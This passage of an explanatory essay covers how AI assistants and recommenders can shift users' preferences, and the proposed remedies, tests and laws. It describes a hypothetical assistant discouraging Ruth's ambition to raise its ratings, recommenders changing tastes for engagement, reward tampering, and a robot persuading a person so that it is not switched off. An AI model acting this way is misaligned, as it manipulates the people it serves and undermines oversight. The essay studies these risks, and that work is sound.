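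People the system hasn't influenced could judge whether a change in a person's goals is acceptable. They may be hard to find when a system has hundreds of millions of users, and their own prejudices could make them reject a change because it is unusual. A panel in 1800 might have found a man's new concern for animals absurd. Outsiders are better placed to judge the method, such as whether the system lied or presented only one side. They can do that without deciding what the person should want, so it makes sense for them to judge only the method and let the person judge the goal.

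### The standards of a role

People already judge influence partly by who exerts it. They expect a tutor to influence a pupil's interests, but they would think a bank clerk was overstepping by trying to change a customer's religion. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that AI systems should likewise follow standards suited to their social roles, and that everyone with a stake in a system should negotiate its standards. An assistant would still learn each user's preferences, but it would treat them as information about how to help rather than as a score to maximize.

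On one account, a good general-purpose assistant would admit uncertainty about what a person values and avoid assuming that a preference from one situation applies in another. If the person faced a hard choice, it would help her make an informed decision without pretending to know which option is best. It would give her deeper values more weight than a passing request, let those values develop, and refuse to help her harm others.

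This departs less from current practice than it sounds. When companies train chatbots on human ratings, they often ask raters whether an answer is helpful, harmless or truthful, not whether they enjoyed it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that such training already teaches models to follow standards, although engineers describe it as learning preferences. That conclusion fits guided ratings from hired raters better than the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ordinary users that OpenAI added to GPT-4o's training.

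Role-based standards distinguish a tutor from a feed better than a single rule about influence would. But Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that an assistant should let values change in "normatively acceptable" ways, which leaves open what counts as legitimate. A role's standards can also be bad; many careers advisers in the 1950s, for example, would have thought it good practice to steer a girl away from physics.

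### Limits on how preferences develop

Kanwal and Tran focus mainly on how preferences develop. Under what they call Constructive Alignment, a system tries to increase a person's well-being over their entire interaction. Nobody can observe well-being directly, so the system uses an estimate, and five limits restrict how it may pursue this goal.

| Limit | What the system must not do | What someone has to decide |
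|---|---|---|
| Inner coherence | Cause too much conflict between the person's wants, goals, commitments and values | How much conflict is too much |
| Reflective endorsement | Leave her wishing, at the end, that things had gone differently | When to ask |
| Bounded influence | Move her preferences too far from where they would otherwise be | The comparison and the limit |
| Epistemic integrity | Make the factual beliefs behind her preferences less accurate | Which evidence counts |
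| Empowerment under uncertainty | Close off her options while it is unsure what she wants | How much uncertainty is too much |

Kanwal and Tran call these limits meta-preferences, although designers would impose them without asking whether a particular person shares them. Together, the limits can distinguish Bob's case from Diana's, which the eight objectives could not. Once converted, Bob would pass the endorsement test because he is glad of the change, but feeding him conspiracy theories would make his beliefs less accurate. A nudge to exercise needn't mislead Diana.

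The limit on influence needs more work. Let Δ(t) be the distance at time t between a person's average preferences under the system and under the baseline policy. The system must satisfy

Δ(0) + Δ(1) + … + Δ(T) ≤ B and Δ(t) < δ at every step,

where B is a total budget and δ is meant to limit how fast preferences shift. But Δ(t) measures how far apart the two sets of preferences are, not how quickly they separated. If δ is 0.3, a jump to 0.29 overnight is within the limit, while a drift to 0.31 over ten years is not. A single lasting shift of 0.1 also uses up 0.1 of the budget at every step. If the steps are months, that makes 1.2 after a year and 6 after five years, although nothing more has changed. Limiting the change from one step to the next would fix the problem with speed. Kanwal and Tran present the formulas as a starting point, so these are faults in a sketch, not in the idea of limiting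 influence.

### Who decides, and who influences them

Kanwal and Tran separate what the AI system does from how designers and institutions set up the interaction, and they want stricter requirements for systems with more influence. They also say that comparing a system's effects with what would happen without intervention can be the wrong test when people's existing preferences reflect addiction or discrimination, because protecting their agency may then require intervention. A system that intervenes for this reason is actively guiding what people come to want.

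Guidance of this kind is sometimes acceptable, as in schools and addiction clinics. It is harder to defend when one company guides millions of people towards its own idea of healthy values. A rule designed to protect people can encourage this. In an example from Kanwal and Tran, a woman works long hours to support her family, but the work undermines that commitment. An assistant could reduce the conflict by helping her find a job with shorter hours or by persuading her to care less about her family. Both would satisfy the limit on inner conflict, so only the other limits could rule out the second.

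It is safer to use such limits mainly to restrict the system's own influence, and to require a person's request, or a role that people openly accept, before the system tries to improve her values. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' proposal also spreads out the power, because different systems would follow different standards. But the people who negotiate those standards may have learned what good help looks like from their own assistants. Buijsman and colleagues point out that language models tend to reflect American values, so the negotiators should include people from other cultures and people who rarely use these systems.

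### An ambition talked away

Ruth, a hypothetical 31-year-old insurance worker, has wanted to be a doctor since she was a child. An AI assistant helps her study for the entrance exam every evening. Over eight months, it asks more and more often whether she is tired, how she would pay for the training, and whether another career might suit her. It never says anything false. Ruth withdraws her application, and a year later she says it was the best decision of her life.

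Suppose the company trains the assistant on ratings, and Ruth gives low ratings on evenings when she fails practice tests. The assistant then has an incentive to change her ambition, because she rates it more highly once she stops studying. To test for intent, engineers could train another copy on simulated students who never give up. If that copy didn't discourage them, the original probably discouraged Ruth because her giving up raised its ratings. If the copy still discouraged them, perhaps because sympathetic questions get good ratings at once, then Ruth's loss of ambition was a side effect.

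Ruth read every message, so no single remark was hidden from her, but she may have missed the pattern. A chart could show her that the assistant raised the idea of quitting once in the first month and 25 times in the eighth. If she then felt manipulated, that would count strongly against the assistant's influence. It is much less clear whether the influence harmed her, because she might have been just as glad if she had become a doctor. For the same reason, her gladness is weak evidence that the assistant treated her well.

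By Ammann's standard, Ruth was free to stop at any time but could hardly correct a course she hadn't noticed. Whether the influence was acceptable could also depend on her earlier meta-preferences. If she had asked the assistant to tell her when her chances looked poor, it had permission to discourage her, though perhaps not to keep doing so for months. If she had asked it to help her keep going on evenings when she wanted to quit, it did the opposite.

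If a woman gives up on becoming a doctor after talking with an AI assistant, her later approval of that change would mean more if she still felt the same after spending a week with someone who became a doctor at 40. She could apply again next year, but that option protects her only if she might want to use it. People who had never used the assistant could read the conversations and judge whether its advice was one-sided, but not whether she should be a doctor.

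The assistant's influence on Ruth may meet some of Kanwal and Tran's limits and breach others. Ruth endorses the outcome, and she may feel less torn than before. But if the questions led her to underestimate her chances, the assistant made her beliefs less accurate, even though it never lied. It may also have closed off an option while it was unsure what she wanted. The verdict depends on whether designers compare the assistant with a human tutor, who might also have discouraged her, or with no tutor at all.

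The clearest way to judge the influence on Ruth is by what a good study assistant would do. Such an assistant could tell her about the cost and the odds, and raise them again if her results changed. It would also tell her about people who succeeded from a similar position, and then help with whatever she chose. Asking her increasingly one-sided questions for eight months falls short of that, however happy she is now.

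Even so, the assistant shouldn't try to revive her ambition. Ruth hasn't asked for that, and it would be a second attempt to change what she wants. The assistant could show her the record of its questions and the next application deadline, and leave the decision to her.

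## Designs and rules meant to limit influence

The company behind Ruth's study assistant could have found the pattern in the assistant's questions by reading eight months of messages, but by then she had withdrawn her application. A forecast made before anyone used the assistant would have helped her more. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) describes a way to forecast how a recommender will change its users' preferences, and a recommender trained to avoid the predicted changes.

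### Forecasting how users will change

The method uses records that platforms already keep.

1. The company collects records of what its past recommenders offered each user and what she picked.
2. A neural network learns to predict each pick. Engineers build it so that it must first estimate the user's preferences at that moment.
3. To test a new recommender, engineers let the network stand in for the user. The recommender offers a list, the network picks an item, and the pick joins the record for the next round.
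4. They repeat this for many users and see where the estimated preferences end up.

The second step requires an assumption about how people choose, because nobody can observe preferences directly. The researchers assumed that people usually, but not always, pick what they value most. If two items are equally common in the list and one is worth v points more to the user, she is e^(βv) times as likely to pick it as the other, where β measures how consistently she picks what she values more. With v = 1, she is about 2.7 times as likely to pick the better item if β is 1, and about 55 times as likely if β is 4.

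A forecast can't show which changes are bad. Instead of trying to list them, the researchers defined "safe shifts", a few changes that designers are willing to trust, and penalized the recommender for moving people away from them. The two safe shifts were no change at all and whatever change a random recommender would cause.

The penalty compares an item's value to the user now with the value it would have had to her after a safe shift. Suppose a listener rates the background music that a service plays her all day at +5, but would have rated it −2 if her taste had not changed. The 7-point gap is a sign that the service has changed her taste to suit its music. In the experiment, the penalized recommender optimized for the sum of three values: an item's value to the user now, to the user as she was at the start, and to the user as she would be after random recommendations.

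### What the penalty achieved

The researchers tested this on simulated users whose preferences were directions on a circle, all starting near 130 degrees. Users with preferences around 80 or 270 degrees chose more consistently, so a recommender could score higher with them. Users also tended to adopt preferences that suited what they expected to see.

The table gives average totals over 1,000 simulated histories. A short-horizon recommender considers only the next choice.

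| Recommender | Value under current preferences (engagement) | Value under initial preferences | Value under preferences after random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short horizon, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long horizon, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Short horizon, penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long horizon, penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Without the penalty, long-horizon training raised engagement from 5.71 to 7.49 but cut the score under users' initial preferences from 1.99 to −0.08. The recommender had changed users' preferences so that they liked things that had originally been worth nothing to them. With the penalty, engagement was 5.28 and the score under initial preferences was 6.21.

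The penalized long-horizon recommender loses about 30% of its engagement, though the researchers describe the loss as slight, and ends up with less engagement than the ordinary short-horizon one. A company that earns money from clicks would need some other reason to accept this loss.

The comparison is also partly circular, because the researchers judged the result by the same sum of three scores that training aimed to raise (16.05 with the penalty, 6.33 without). The higher sum shows that training worked, but it isn't independent evidence that users were better off. The researchers also chose a simulation that would reward influencing users, and they say that real settings may differ.

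A real company would have to rely on the learned network, so the researchers also trained recommenders on the network's forecasts and tested them on the true simulated users. The penalty still helped, raising the sum from 3.36 to 15.52. But the forecasts could be badly wrong. For the unpenalized long-horizon recommender in the table, the network estimated the last score at +2.05, when it was actually −1.09, though it still ranked that recommender below the penalized one. An auditor could therefore use such a network to choose between two recommenders, but shouldn't treat its forecasts as evidence that either one is harmless.

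### Why compare with a random recommender?

Ideally, the researchers would have compared each user with a version of herself who could see everything on offer and fully control how her tastes developed. Nobody can collect data on such a person, so they used a random recommender as an approximation, since it at least removes the program's choices.

Whoever fills the catalogue still influences the user. If an app has two million football videos and 40 about Hungarian folk dance, a random feed will show folk dance about once in 50,000 recommendations. A folk dance fan might drift towards football on that feed, and the penalty would treat the drift as natural. Few people would use a random feed for a year, so a company would have little data on its long-term effects.

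The penalty can also discourage welcome changes. Suppose a friend takes a listener to the opera and she loves it. Neither safe shift includes the friend, so opera's rating stays the same in two of the three scores, and the recommender has an incentive to keep playing her old favourites. The researchers acknowledge that their list of safe shifts is incomplete and that the penalty will therefore count some harmless changes against a recommender.

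### Moving programs between groups of users

Context swapping does not require a forecast. Krueger and colleagues train several programs side by side, each with its own group of users, and move every program to the next group after each step. If a program turns its users into football fans, it has moved to another group by the time they start clicking more, so a different program gets those clicks.

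This worked in the unit test where a bad prediction makes the next one easier. The program that made the bad prediction moved on, so its successor got the easier task and a better ranking. Population-based training therefore no longer favoured the program that had made the bad prediction. In both unit tests, failures fell almost to their level under ordinary training. The main exception was the prisoner's dilemma test with ten programs and selection after every step, where programs still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

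Swapping programs between groups of readers did not work in the news simulation. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) give two reasons in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*. Each program eventually returns to a group it has already changed, so swapping weakens the incentive to change readers but does not remove it. The groups also become less alike as their readers change, so they are no longer comparable.

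When Farquhar and colleagues reran the simulation, swapping slowed the programs' learning at first, and readers' interests changed less. Later, swapping made the programs more accurate, and readers' interests ended up changing more. Readers in this simulation become more interested in any topic they see. An accurate program keeps showing each reader the same topics, so it changes her interests quickly even if it gains nothing by doing so.

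Context swapping also assumes that the groups don't affect one another, which would be hard to arrange on a platform where people share articles with their friends.

### Scoring as if the person had not changed

Farquhar and colleagues instead propose changing what the score counts. They call part of the world "delicate" if designers can't easily say what state it should be in and a system could easily harm it on purpose. A person's political beliefs might be an example. Their path-specific objective gives the system credit for the effects of its actions, except those that pass through the delicate part.

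Let a be the action the system is considering, ā a default action, and Z the delicate part. Z_a is how Z would develop after a, and Z_ā is how it would develop after ā. An ordinary system maximizes the expected value of U(a, Z_a), where U is the total reward, whereas a path-specific system maximizes that of U(a, Z_ā).

Suppose a video app can show a viewer football highlights, which get 0.2 expected clicks today and another 3 this month by making her a football fan. Or it can show her a folk dance video, which gets 0.3 expected clicks today and doesn't change her interests. The ordinary score is 3.2 for football and 0.3 for folk dance. The path-specific score leaves out the clicks that come from her new interest in football, so football scores 0.2, folk dance still scores 0.3, and the app shows folk dance.

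Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the idea with an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round earns 1 point. The short way would earn 10, but someone standing beside a river is blocking it. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short way. A path-specific agent calculates its score as if the person will stay there whatever it does. Pushing therefore gains it nothing, and it goes the long way.

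If the person falls in by accident, the path-specific agent takes the short way. Farquhar and colleagues see this as an advantage, because the agent adapts to changes it didn't seek. But its score doesn't reward it for pulling the person out. A video app trained this way would have no incentive to make viewers anxious, but if some became anxious anyway, it would show them whatever anxious people click on.

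Farquhar and colleagues also tested the method in the news simulation. They treated readers' interests as delicate, but not readers' loyalty to the service, because earning loyalty through good recommendations seemed fine. Across 100 runs, readers' interests changed less than under ordinary training. The method lost little accuracy and took less than 15% longer to train.

Interests still changed, because even random recommendations changed them. Removing the incentive is therefore enough only if the delicate part is "stable", meaning that side effects are unlikely to do it much harm. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since people already face influence from many directions. The X experiment gives some reason to doubt this, because the ranked feed changed some opinions and nobody has shown that it had learned to change them.

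Estimating the score is difficult too. Designers have to know how often a viewer would click if she had seen the football highlights but her interests had developed as though she hadn't, and no such viewer exists. Farquhar and colleagues explain that beyond a single step, designers can't estimate this number from experiments alone and need a simulation or further assumptions. Designers also have to decide what counts as delicate, which is an ethical question.

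Carroll and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that this approach resembles natural-shift reward, so it can also serve preferences the real person no longer has.

### Remedies for reward tampering

Designers might hope to borrow a solution from research on reward tampering, which occurs when a system changes the rule that scores it. For example, a cleaning robot might edit the file that sets how clean a floor has to be. One remedy is to score the robot by the rule that would have applied if it had left the file alone, so it gains nothing by editing the file.

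Kasirzadeh and Evans consider four such remedies for recommenders. The robot's designers intended a particular rule, and nothing the robot does can change what they intended. A recommender instead changes the user, which Kasirzadeh and Evans describe as tampering with how the world responds rather than with the reward. Three of the remedies fail because a recommender has to learn from clicks, which depend on the user's interests.

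The fourth remedy could work in principle. Engineers learn a model of what a user likes, freeze it, and reward the recommender for the clicks that the frozen model predicts instead of real clicks. Farquhar and colleagues count this as a simple path-specific objective, with the user's preferences fixed at their current value.

But a frozen model goes out of date. If the user becomes interested in politics on her own, the recommender will keep offering her very little of it. If engineers update the model from her clicks, it will again reflect the recommender's influence, unless they can separate the changes the recommender caused from the rest. Kasirzadeh and Evans credit the 2022 forecasting work with some progress on this but call for more research. They conclude that research on tampering offers no quick fix.

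### Does it help if the system is unsure?

Russell's alternative to the standard model is an assistance game, in which a person and a machine share one reward function that only the person knows.

*The Off-Switch Game* (2016) shows why uncertainty about what its user wants can make a machine safer. Suppose a robot thinks an action has a 60% chance of being worth +10 to its user and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Acting immediately is worth 2 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the robot waits for her decision and she stops it whenever the action would be bad for her, the average rises to 0.6 × 10 = 6. The robot therefore has a reason to let her switch it off, as long as it remains uncertain and she is reasonably rational.

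Now suppose the robot can talk to her first, and that afterwards she is certain to value the action at +10. If the score uses her values after the conversation, persuading her is worth 10, which beats waiting. The robot still defers to her judgement, but only after changing it. If the score uses her original values, persuading her is worth only 2, because she will now approve the action even when she would originally have stopped it. The robot then does better to learn her views without changing them.

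So uncertainty gives a machine a reason not to corrupt its own evidence, but only if something else has already settled whose preferences count. Fixing those preferences at the start brings back the problems of initial reward, as with Derek the poet.

A machine that is unsure what a person wants may still manipulate her and then correct for the effect on her request. In an example from *Human Control* (2023), a person wants one of three actions, and a machine can manipulate her into asking for the next one in the sequence instead. If the machine estimates that she is probably susceptible, its best policy is to manipulate her and then infer what she wanted from her distorted request. If she is actually immune, the machine applies the same correction to an accurate request and takes the wrong action.

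*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a repeated game in which the person may have a new preference every round. It presents the first efficient learning methods with a guarantee for such games. Over many rounds, the average reward approaches at least 63% of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned. The guarantee assumes that the whole sequence of preferences is settled before play begins, so the machine cannot influence them.

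They also prove that the assumption is needed. Suppose an adversary chooses each preference after seeing the earlier rounds, and the person has nine signals for ten possible preferences. The assistant gets a point each time it guesses the preference correctly. Any learning method can then fall at least 40 points short of the best fixed strategies in every 100 rounds. That is at most 60% of those strategies' score, so the 63% guarantee fails.

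The proof doesn't imply that assistants will manipulate their users, because the adversary in it is not the assistant, and real assistants don't usually try to make their users unpredictable. But the guarantee doesn't cover an assistant whose advice changes what the user wants next.

### What companies rank, train and test for

The remedies that companies use are simpler. YouTube asks a sample of viewers to rate videos from one to five stars, and counts their watch time as valued only if they give four or five. A model trained on these ratings predicts them for viewers who didn't answer a survey, and YouTube uses the predictions to help rank videos.

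Surveys can correct for clicks on things people don't want, such as the hostile political tweets in the study by Milli and colleagues, but not for changes in what people want. Once converted, Bob would give his conspiracy videos five stars. Surveys also produce far less data than clicks, and people who answer them may differ from people who don't.

Chatbot companies have started to train against sycophancy directly. For GPT-5, released in August 2025, OpenAI scored the model's answers for sycophancy and used those scores as a reward signal. The company reported that, by its own measurements, sycophantic answers were less common than with the latest GPT-4o, by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users.

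A test for flattery doesn't measure what happens to users. The persuasion trials by Hackenburg and colleagues showed that a chatbot can change someone's mind without flattering her. General tests can also miss selective flattery, as they often did with the chatbots that Williams and colleagues trained.

Some developers test for manipulation as a possible large-scale danger. In September 2025, Google DeepMind added a harmful-manipulation threshold to its Frontier Safety Framework, which sets out when a model's abilities require extra precautions. A model reaches the threshold if someone could misuse it to systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, likely causing severe harm. In its safety report on Gemini 3 Pro that November, Google concluded that the model had not reached the threshold.

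In March 2026, Google DeepMind reported studies with more than 10,000 people in Britain, the United States and India. The studies measured how often a model used manipulative techniques and how much it changed what people believed and did. How often the model used the techniques didn't reliably predict how much it influenced people, so a test that only counts manipulative sentences could miss a persuasive model or flag an ineffective one.

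In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the severe risks that its Preparedness Framework tracks. It said it would instead handle persuasion through rules on how its models behave and how customers may use them, such as restrictions on political campaigning.

The DeepMind threshold targets harm that results from changes in people's beliefs and behaviour. A model could gradually make millions of people care less about their friends and still stay below the threshold, because nobody would be misusing the model and no single high-stakes decision would be involved.

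### What the law forbids

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the technique seriously impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A second ban covers systems that exploit people's age, disability or social or economic situation.

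The law can apply even if no one intended the distortion. In its guidelines on Article 5, the European Commission notes that a system may learn manipulative techniques from its training data or from human feedback that rewards them. The ban could therefore cover a chatbot that learned to manipulate people without anyone asking it to.

But the requirement of significant harm excludes a lot. Under the guidelines, for example, a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking isn't banned, even if quitting causes some distress, because it isn't likely to cause significant harm. Article 5 therefore covers a change in someone's preferences only if it leads to a harmful decision. Ruth would have a weak case, since her assistant never lied and she is glad of the outcome.

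The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to explain the main factors behind their recommendations. The largest platforms must also offer at least one feed that doesn't rely on profiling the user, and must assess and reduce serious risks from their design, including risks to mental health and public debate. In February 2026, the European Commission reached a preliminary finding that TikTok had broken the law with addictive features such as infinite scroll, autoplay and highly personalized recommendations.

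These rules target compulsive use and the harm it can do. Offering a feed without profiling lets users leave the profiled one, but the X experiment suggests that switching may not undo changes that have already happened.

China's rules on human-like AI services took effect on 15 July 2026. They apply to AI that imitates a human personality and interacts with people emotionally, such as companion chatbots. China's internet regulator published a draft of the rules in December 2025 that barred providers from designing services to replace people's social lives, control their psychology or make them addicted. The draft also required providers to remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use.

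Of these laws, the Chinese rules come closest to addressing a change in what people want, because they cover emotional dependence, which involves wanting a chatbot's company. But time spent is a poor way to detect dependence. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, friendly chatbots raised people's interest in AI companionship with at most ten minutes of conversation a day, far too little to trigger a two-hour reminder.
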